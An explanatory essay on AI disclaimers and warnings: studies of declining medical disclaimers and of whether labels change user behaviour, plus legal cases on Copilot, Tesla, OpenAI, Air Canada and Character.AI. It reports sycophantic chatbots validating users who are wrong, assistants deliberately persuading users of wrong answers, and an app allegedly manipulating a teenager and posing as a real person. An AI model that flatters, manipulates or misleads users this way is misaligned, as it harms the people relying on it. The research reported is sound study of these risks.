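AI models were including fewer medical disclaimers in their answers while regulators were asking for more notices. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sonali Sharma and two colleagues put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They collected the questions from common internet searches, had a physician review them, and asked each model every question three times. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models.

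The decline is real, but its starting point is less certain. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which put disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but averaged about 13% on the other four subjects. One Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised the 2024 average to 7.5% with a rate of 57.2%. If all nine models from that year count equally, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%, so most had nearly stopped giving disclaimers by then.

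The researchers also tested models on medical images and reported a similar fall in disclaimers, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second number doesn't fit their other results. Google's 2025 model gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the mammograms and skin images. With the four models weighted equally, the average would be about 10% even if the other three gave none.

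The researchers counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly stated the model's limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to consult a doctor did not count. They also accessed the models through developer APIs, which don't show the permanent notice that appears under a chat box. An ordinary user might therefore have seen a general notice beneath an answer that the study recorded as having no disclaimer.

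Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers disappeared. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have put fluent conversation and user engagement ahead of caution. They also found that models that diagnosed images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. Developers may have decided that accurate models needed fewer warnings, or newer models may have been more accurate and less cautious for unrelated reasons. Users who complained about repeatedly being told they were talking to an AI may also have had some influence.

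Losing generic disclaimers is arguably an improvement. "I am an AI, not a doctor" tells most people nothing new, and it takes the place of more useful advice, such as "If the pain spreads to your arm, call an ambulance now." The study would have counted an answer with only that advice as lacking a disclaimer. But the study doesn't show whether models replaced the old disclaimers with better advice or with nothing. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting it is sensible, but putting one in every answer would bring back the problem of repetition.

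The researchers finished testing in April 2025, and the leading companies have since released several generations of models, so the 0.97% figure may be wrong for current models. The 500 questions are public, and anyone who repeats the count should also record whether the answers to the emergency questions tell people to get help.

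## Testing whether a warning changes what users do

Counting disclaimers, as Sharma and colleagues did, shows how often chatbots warn people but not whether the warnings make any difference. A warning can prevent harm only if the user notices it, understands it, believes that it applies to the answer on the screen, and then either decides not to use the answer or checks it and finds the error.

Some users drop out at each step, and the losses compound. Suppose 80% of users notice a warning, 90% of those understand it, half of those think it applies to their question, 40% of those check the answer, and 60% of those find the mistake. The warning then protects fewer than 9% of users. If the company enlarged the text until everyone noticed it, the figure would rise only to about 11%. If it made checking easy enough that 80% of those who thought the warning applied to them checked, the figure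 would double to about 17%.

### Noticing a warning is not enough

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, much like the notices the EU now requires. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

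In the second group, 97.8% of people correctly recalled the label afterwards, but the label had no meaningful effect on their support for the policy. Their support rose by 13.1 points out of 100, compared with 12.6 in the group without a label and only 6.3 in the third group.

The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of each group, including the group without a label, knew they had been talking to an AI. A label might matter more on a telephone call, where people could mistake the AI for a human. The warning "AI can make mistakes" may have the same weakness, since most people in Kelley and colleagues' survey already believed it.

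In the same experiment, almost 30% of the people who had seen no label remembered seeing one. A company that asks users whether they noticed a warning will therefore get some false positives, so it should ask the same question of people who never saw the warning.

### Why trust is a poor measure

People don't always know what influenced them, so asking users how much they trust a chatbot is an easy but unreliable way to judge a warning. In the small survey reported in *The Transparency Trap*, people rated how much a disclaimer had affected their opinion of a text. They gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5 even when the text had no disclaimer, compared with averages between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with disclaimers.

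A warning can also lower trust without changing what people do. The best evidence comes from an experiment on *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and five colleagues recruited people who had been in a personal dispute, such as one over leaving someone out or interfering in someone's business. Each of the 2,610 people in the final sample discussed the dispute over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

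One group saw no label. The other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy label identified the chatbot as AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The impact label added to this that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The other two labels made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) These effects are small. With an effect of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw the label would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

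The labels did not reliably change what people thought about their dispute. People who had seen the specific labels were about as convinced they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who had seen none. They also felt just as understood and validated by the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling. If so, a label that appeals to the user's judgement does not change it.

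The labels may still have had a useful effect. Before the experiment began, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. They estimated that the two specific labels reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09, but the true effects could plausibly be as large as 0.19 or 0.20. The experiment also had no group with a chatbot that didn't flatter, so it can't show how much the flattery influenced people in the first place. And it recorded what people said they should do, not whether anyone apologised. Still, a product team that had measured only trust would have concluded that the two specific labels worked.

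### General warnings about mistakes

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people catch an AI's errors while working on a task. It distinguishes relying on an answer from scepticism (recognising that the answer may be wrong) and verification (checking it). All eighteen studies it classifies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. Researchers therefore seldom know at which step a warning failed.

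The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied, but only three of the eighteen studies tested a general warning or disclaimer.

One of the three used ChatGPT's own warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The students chose one, read an argument for the other that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT, and could then change their answer. They switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

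The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. The results are compatible with the warning either halving or doubling the number of switches. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people in earlier experiments gave to advisers, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. And because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, the students had no clear error to catch.

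Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a better test of over-reliance. They asked 400 people to answer difficult logic questions from a law school entrance exam and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. People answered once on their own, saw advice from an AI that was often wrong, and answered again. One group got the advice as it was, and a second got it with a reminder to verify it. A third group got the advice with the words the AI was least certain of highlighted. A fourth got the AI's reasoning without its final answer.

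The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

People who saw the last two versions also seem to have rejected more good advice, although these differences could be due to chance. A team that looked only at bad advice would miss this and choose one of those versions. Rejecting more good advice would matter a great deal in a reliable product. If 90% of the advice people disagreed with had been good, and they had behaved as in the table, highlighting would have reduced the share of correct decisions from 64% to 53%, while the reminder would have raised it to about 70%.

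The plain reminder significantly improved people's use of advice on the logic questions, but not their use of advice about the beans. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of how well people distinguished good advice from bad, and only the improvement on the logic questions was significant, so it could easily be luck. Each person also saw the reminder only a few times, and the researchers expect such reminders to lose their effect with long use.

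### Sources and descriptions of likely failures

Making an answer easier to check may do more than warning people about it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without links or an explanation, people agreed with it 78% of the time. Adding links reduced this to 68%, while adding an explanation raised it to 83%. Both made people more likely to agree with correct answers. An explanation can therefore make a product more persuasive without helping users tell when it is wrong.

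The links helped even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people got the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole difference. More worrying, people who opened a source still got the wrong answer almost two thirds of the time. The researchers also chose links to real and relevant pages, which chatbots don't always provide.

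Measuring only trust would have been misleading here too, but in the opposite direction. People thought Theta's wrong answers were better justified when they came with links, yet followed those answers less often.

Another approach is to tell users where a system tends to fail. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, Cabrera and colleagues found that such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three areas. By contrast, the review reports that Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation. This suggests that users benefit from knowing which answers to doubt, but none of the reviewed studies compared a risky subject with a safer one in the same experiment. A team that wants to warn users about a specific risk, such as false legal citations,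 will have to run its own test.

### Telling people to be careful when they can't tell what is wrong

People might learn from experience which assistants to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. In the third, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then got advice from an AI assistant on five of them. Some students got the advice as a one-line hint, and the others got it in a conversation. On the first four questions, the assistant either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and both kinds of assistant argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students were told the correct answer after each question.

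| Students talked out of their correct fifth answer in conversation | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had given four wrong answers in a row persuaded 48% of students to accept a fifth, while one that had been right until then persuaded 38% to accept its first wrong answer. The earlier mistakes therefore did not make students noticeably harder to persuade. The ten-point gap is within the range of chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer bad advice.

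The instructions warned the students that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. Every student in the conversations saw this warning, so the experiment can't show how much it helped, but it clearly didn't help enough. Such a warning is useful to someone who can recognise a doubtful answer or look it up, but the students had been told not to use outside sources and had only their own knowledge to go on.

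In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong assistant as wrong more often than the consistently right one. Yet by the final question, each assistant persuaded about 90% of them. They had some idea that one was less reliable but didn't act on it, much like the people who had seen the sycophancy labels.

Feedback helped students resist the bad assistant, but it also made them more likely to accept the good one's single error. Of the students who had learned that the good assistant was right four times, two thirds gave up a correct answer when it was wrong. As products become more accurate, users may be more likely to believe each remaining error. A permanent warning will then seem less and less relevant, because the user's own experience contradicts it.

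The researchers had told the assistants to be as persuasive as possible, so an ordinary chatbot that gives a wrong answer by mistake might convince fewer people. But the results suggest that a company should give users a quick way to check whether an answer is right. For example, a coding assistant can run the program it wrote, and a travel assistant can show the airline's timetable beside its answer. When nobody can check an answer for months, as with much financial advice, telling users to be careful helps them very little.

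### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure can also make people worse off. The best-known examples involve conflicts of interest, where an adviser profits if the client makes a bad choice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosing the conflict can make the advice more biased. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes the experiment, in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from better-informed advisers, some of whom earned more when the guess was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive. The guessers didn't correct enough for the exaggeration, and earned less than guessers who knew nothing about the conflict.

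The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the client to discount what they say, or because they feel it is acceptable to exaggerate once the client has been warned.

In a Pittsburgh experiment reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain had advisers help strangers choose between two lotteries. Some advisers won a prize of their own only if the other person chose the worse lottery. When these advisers recommended the worse lottery without disclosing their interest, 53% of people followed the advice. When they disclosed it, people trusted the advice less, but 81% followed it. The people advised felt pressure to help the adviser and were uncomfortable refusing. The effect was weaker when somebody else disclosed the conflict, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later.

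Most chatbot users already decide in private, and probably few worry about disappointing a chatbot, so this social pressure should usually be weak. It could be stronger for users who are attached to a companion chatbot. The effect on advisers may be more relevant to AI companies. Managers who have put "AI can make mistakes" under the text box may feel less obliged to fix the mistakes. This is only a hypothesis, since these experiments tested individual advisers, not companies.

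Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these positive results often come from unrealistic situations that make the adviser's lying far too obvious. Their objection may partly apply to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's finding that disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence. Participants who were shown the instructions read an order to conceal the chatbot's purpose, which few companies would publish. A shopping assistant is more likely to carry a line such as "We may earn a commission", which could have a much smaller effect, or even the opposite of the one a regulator wants.

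### A test plan for a product team

A hypothetical company has a chatbot that helps people fill in tax returns. The company knows from its records that the chatbot sometimes uses last year's allowances. It wants to know whether to replace the warning "AI can make mistakes" with "This assistant sometimes uses last year's allowances. Check each amount here", followed by a link to the tax authority's page.

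The team needs to assign participants at random to three groups: one that sees no warning, one that sees the old warning and one that sees the new warning. The chatbot must give all three groups the same answers. Without the first group, the team could learn whether the new warning works better than the old one, but not whether the old one had any effect. A company that has to display a warning by law can still leave it out of a simulation.

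Participants should complete returns for invented taxpayers, so that no one files a wrong return because of the test, and receive a bonus for getting them right. Each session might contain ten questions, with an outdated allowance planted in one answer. The error should be a kind the chatbot really makes, and participants must be able to discover it by following the link. It should also be rare, because in several of the experiments above at least half of the advice was wrong, which could make people more suspicious than in ordinary use. Participants should agree beforehand to some deception and learn the correct answers at the end.

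Knowing about AI may not protect people from errors planted in its suggestions. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had none. The team should therefore not assume that only ordinary customers need the warning, or test it only on its own engineers.

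The main result should be whether the wrong allowance ends up in the completed return. To find where the warning fails, the team should also record who opened the link, which of them still missed the error, and how often people rejected correct answers. If few people open the link, the team can move or reword it. If many open it and still miss the error, the problem is the page it leads to. Questions about trust can come at the end, as additional information.

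The number of participants needed depends on the smallest improvement that would justify adding the warning. Suppose 60% of people copy the wrong allowance without a warning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, the team needs about 385 people in each group. To detect a fall to 55%, it needs about 1,530. A test with 50 people per group will probably find no effect even if the warning works, so the team shouldn't then report that warnings make no difference.

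Showing that a warning has practically no effect also requires a large test. The team first has to decide the largest effect it would ignore. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their limit at 3.7 points in either direction. They found that the AI label's effect was very probably between −2.0 and 2.1 points, so they could reasonably call it negligible. With a limit of five percentage points, the tax test would need roughly 1,650 people per group.

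Most customers will have seen the warning many times, so testing it in a single session, when it is still new, is not enough. Participants should use the chatbot with the same warning for several weeks and return for more sessions, perhaps after two and six weeks. Between sessions, the team should not reveal which answers were wrong, because feedback changes how much people rely on the chatbot. Some participants should meet their first planted error only in the final session. Otherwise, the team can't distinguish people who have stopped noticing the warning from people who have become suspicious after catching an earlier error. If a fifth of participants are likely to drop out, the team should start with about 480 per group instead of 385. It should also compare dropout between groups, since people who find the warning annoying may be more likely to leave.

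Before seeing the results, the team should decide how many rejected correct answers it would accept for each error avoided. Suppose the new warning reduces the share of wrong answers that people use from 60% to 50%, but raises the share of correct answers they reject from 5% to 10%. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are wrong in practice, then among 1,000 answers people will use two fewer wrong ones and reject 49 more correct ones. That may be a good trade-off if a wrong allowance leads to a fine and a customer who rejects an answer spends a minute on the tax authority's website, but it would be a bad one for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

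## What a disclaimer can and cannot do for the seller

A warning that users ignore may still help the company that wrote it, depending on the kind of dispute, because the law applies a different test to each. Microsoft's consumer terms, for example, include the sentence "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice." Microsoft could show it to a regulator who thinks an advertisement promised too much, cite it to a customer who wants money back, or use it to argue that an injured person knew the risk.

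| Use of the sentence | What decides whether it works | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an advertisement | What an ordinary buyer understands | Anyone who sees the advertisement |
| Limiting a contract | Whether the customer agreed, and whether the law allows the term | The customer who agreed |
| Answering a claim for injury | Whether the product was reasonably safe and the warning adequate | Anyone the product harms |

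A disclaimer may limit the compensation a customer can claim, even if the customer clicked "I agree" without reading it. But an unread disclaimer doesn't correct the advertisement that persuaded the customer to subscribe, and it can't bind someone who never agreed to it but is harmed by the product.

### Small print can narrow a headline but not reverse it

A disclaimer can make a claim more exact, but it usually can't undo a claim it contradicts. If an advertisement says that an assistant summarises long documents, a note adding "up to 80,000 words" makes the claim more exact. If the headline is "Get answers to your legal questions", the note "Not for legal use" contradicts it. The legal test is the advertisement's net impression, which usually comes from the headline because more people see it and it is the reason they buy. If a contradictory note could override the headline, sellers could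 promise anything and retract it at the bottom of the page.

A writer can test a disclaimer by moving it into the headline at the same size. "Summarises documents of up to 80,000 words" is still a good headline, but "Your AI lawyer, not for legal use" contradicts itself, and the only remedy is to change the claim.

### Copilot: entertainment at home, productivity at work

In April 2026, people on social media noticed that Microsoft's terms contained the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." The Next Web (2026) contrasted this with product pages promising to "transform the way you work".

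A Microsoft spokesperson said the phrase "for entertainment purposes only" was "legacy language" from Copilot's origins as a search companion in Bing, and promised to change it in the next update. That does not explain why Microsoft kept the phrase. According to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*, terms going back to 2023 described the services as "for entertainment purposes". Microsoft rewrote the document in October 2025 and added the word "only". The same document told people to check Copilot's information "before you make decisions or act", which makes little sense for a product meant only for entertainment.

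The mockery was partly misdirected, because the "entertainment only" terms excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs, unless a particular app or service stated otherwise. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explains that business customers have separate product terms and a data protection agreement. But Microsoft had given the consumer and office products nearly the same name, and the heading of the consumer terms did not make clear that they were for individuals.

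Microsoft has since revised several related documents. ConductAtlas, which tracks such changes, quotes a clause dated May 2026 in its record *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*. The clause, probably from Microsoft's general consumer agreement, warns that AI output may be "inaccurate, incorrect, harmful, offensive, or misleading" and tells people not to rely on it exclusively. According to a summary by Microsoft (2026), a new version of that agreement in September clarified which versions of Copilot it covers. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that the business terms changed again on 15 November, when the company clarified its rules on AI output. Neither summary mentions the entertainment phrase, so a writer would need to check the Copilot terms before quoting it as current.

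America's advertising self-regulator had already reviewed Microsoft's claims for the business product. The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the decision that closed the review, restates the rule that a disclosure has to be easy to notice and understand, and that it "cannot contradict the main message" of the advertisement. It shows how the rule works for ordinary product limits:

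- Microsoft advertised that Copilot could summarise "large amounts of data". Its support pages gave limits of about 80,000 words for summaries and 3,000 for rewriting, but the claims did not link to those pages. The reviewers did not accept the pages as proper disclosures. They let the claims stand anyway, because Microsoft's records showed that very few users ever reached the limits.
- Microsoft also advertised that Copilot worked "seamlessly across all your data". Its Business Chat feature could write the text of a report, but users had to paste the text into Word themselves. The reviewers thought that the shared name Copilot would hide this difference from buyers, and asked Microsoft to disclose it clearly.
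- Microsoft claimed that between 67% and 75% of users "say they are more productive", based on a survey of 885 people. The reviewers decided that the exact figures suggested a measured gain, which a survey of opinions could not prove, despite the word "say". They told Microsoft to drop the claim or disclose its basis.

Microsoft argued that its business customers typically spend about nine months in a sales process, during which they can ask questions. The reviewers replied that later information can't correct a misleading advertisement that drew the customer into that process. Microsoft disagreed with some of the conclusions but promised to follow the recommendations.

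If nine months of conversations with sales staff do not correct a misleading advertisement, a sentence in the terms of use is unlikely to. The statement that consumer Copilot is for entertainment would have been useless as a defence of an advertisement promoting it for serious work.

### Tesla: when the product's name is the claim

Tesla sold driver-assistance software under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It told drivers that they had to supervise both, but its website also described a system able to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

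California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge agreed and proposed suspending both of Tesla's California licences for 30 days. In its final decision that December, the DMV adopted the judge's findings but permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

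Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licences, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already renamed another product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that Tesla defended itself partly by arguing that the DMV had known about the names for years. A company can fairly complain if a regulator tolerates a name for years and then demands a heavy penalty, and that is a good reason to give the company time to change the name. But the regulator's delay doesn't affect what a buyer thinks "Full Self-Driving" means. Tesla could also point out that pilots who use an autopilot still have to watch their instruments. That argument is stronger for "Autopilot" than for "Full Self-Driving",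 but most car buyers have never flown a plane and may not know what an autopilot requires of the pilot.

"Supervised" in the new name comes close to contradicting the claim rather than narrowing it, since a car that fully drives itself shouldn't need a supervisor. The DMV accepted the name. The limit is at least part of the name, so everyone who reads the claim also reads the limit.

### What a contract can limit

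Copilot's disclaimers are more likely to protect Microsoft as contract terms. In the October 2025 version of the terms, Microsoft gives no warranty of any kind, makes users "solely responsible" for tasks Copilot carries out at their request, and requires them to cover its losses from claims connected with their use. OpenAI's users accept that they rely on its output at their "sole risk", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*.

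American courts usually enforce such terms if the customer had reasonable notice of them and clearly agreed, whether or not the customer read them. A disclaimer that does nothing to correct an advertisement can therefore still defeat a claim for a refund.

The law limits how far a disclaimer can protect a seller. American states apply the Uniform Commercial Code to sales of goods, and courts often borrow its rules for software. Under the code, a general disclaimer can't cancel a specific promise if the two can't be reconciled. A seller who promises in the contract that a program reads handwriting is still bound by that promise, even if the contract also says there are no warranties. The code also presumes that a term limiting compensation for injuries from consumer goods is unfair. In Britain, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by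 its negligence.

### Warnings and false statements about people

People who never used the product have agreed to nothing, so a seller can't use its contract against them. A warning to the user may still help the seller. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit that did not involve Mark Walters, an American radio host. The response included a false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation, and Walters sued OpenAI.

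In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, explains that the court had three independent reasons:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen repeated warnings. ChatGPT had also told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began, as AEI, an American think tank, points out. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.
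- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to avoid errors industry-leading.
- He admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he could not recover any other kind.

According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters argued that OpenAI must have known it was spreading false information because it kept warning people that its statements were unreliable. The court replied that a company isn't negligent just because it knows mistakes are possible. Otherwise, anyone who operated a language model would be liable for every error, however careful they were.

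The ruling is less useful to sellers than it looks. The warnings mattered because the only reader was a sceptical journalist who had seen them. If he had believed the accusation and published it, his readers would have seen no warning. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers limited lessons (*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Tedone adds that as people come to trust AI more, courts may find it harder to assume that users don't take its answers as fact.

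On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, Germany, gave much less weight to users' general knowledge. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to subscription scams, although none of the cited sources made the connection. Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this argument and banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

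PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that AI Overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if users had to verify each one. That reasoning could also apply to other companies selling quick answers. The court also observed that the overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable. A visible warning might have answered that point, but not the objection about usefulness.

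Security Management reports that the ruling is preliminary and that Google plans to appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm are moving in the same direction under different laws. Germany's highest civil court may take up the question in an appeal from Hamm.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation case against Google. He alleges that its earlier chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge said the case might eventually raise new questions about AI, but applied ordinary defamation rules at this early stage. Starbuck has not yet proved his allegations. The two American rulings don't conflict, because Walters lost at a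 later stage, after both sides had gathered evidence.

### Why Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a normal ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* reports that the reply linked to a page with the real rule, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused him the reduction.

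In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal had to find that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was wrong or misleading, that the company had been negligent in giving it, that Moffatt relied on it, and that he lost money as a result.

Air Canada suggested in its defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, picks out this passage as one of the two most important. According to Business Law Today, the airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why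 a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. This resembles the rule for advertisements, since the correct information was available but contradicted the chatbot's answer.

Air Canada also mentioned its contract terms but didn't give the tribunal the relevant part, and it doesn't seem to have relied on any warning in the chat window. The case therefore doesn't show whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to argue against when a company answers questions about its own prices, because the company knows the right answer and the customer doesn't.

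### Injuries and the duty to warn

In a *failure-to-warn* claim, an injured person argues that the seller should have told users about a danger. The person must show that the seller knew or should have known about the danger, that it was not obvious, that the seller gave no adequate warning, and that such a warning would probably have prevented the harm. A warning defeats the claim only if it described that danger clearly enough to people who could act on it.

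*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how an accurate notice can fail to address the alleged danger. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. She alleged that the app's design made him dependent and manipulated him. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, her claims included failure to warn, under both negligence and product liability law.

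The app displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. A user could believe this and still become dependent, as readers become attached to characters in novels. The notice also gave parents no reason to expect the harm Garcia alleged. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her complaint as alleging that the program "misrepresents itself as a real person", and if that is true, the app contradicted its own notice.

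In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't decide whether the notice was adequate. The judge accepted that the app could legally be a product, as long as the alleged defect was in its design and not in "ideas or expressions within the app". This matters because, as The Dispatch explains, a seller can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable steps to prevent harm.

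In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope or lead to so many lawsuits that they destroy the AI industry. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide her case.

In 2019, a Florida driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, bent down to find a dropped phone, and the car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive, and this driver admitted that he had not. In August 2025, a jury still found Tesla one third responsible and liable for about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The instructions helped Tesla to the extent that the jury put most of the blame on the driver, but Benavides Leon had no chance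 to read them.

Evidence that users ignore warnings, such as the experiments described earlier, can help either side in a lawsuit. A company can argue that the lack of a better warning didn't cause the harm, because the user would have ignored it. Some American states make this argument harder by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning. The injured person can argue that a company which knew its warnings didn't work should have changed the product. Under American product law, a company should generally adopt a reasonable safer design rather than rely on a warning that leaves a serious danger in place.

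In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's health advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. If the allegations are true, a court may soon have to weigh that general disclaimer against the specific answers he received.

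### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives sellers less room to rely on disclaimers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

A company can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person under the directive. The previous directive, from 1985, contained the same ban, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. A term such as "use at your own risk" therefore won't protect an AI company selling in Europe against a claim that the directive covers.

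Warnings still count, but in a more limited way. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how the seller presented it, including its instructions. But the directive's introductory text states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a seller can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, perhaps by ignoring a clear instruction.

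The directive also helps people who can't examine how a complex system works. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Many AI disputes will remain outside these rules. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover damage to a reputation or purely financial loss, so Moffatt could not have used it. It also excludes information as such, which is similar to the American judge's exclusion of "ideas or expressions". Lawyers will probably argue for years about whether a chatbot's dangerous medical answer is information or the output of defective software.

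### Is it fair to make the user responsible?

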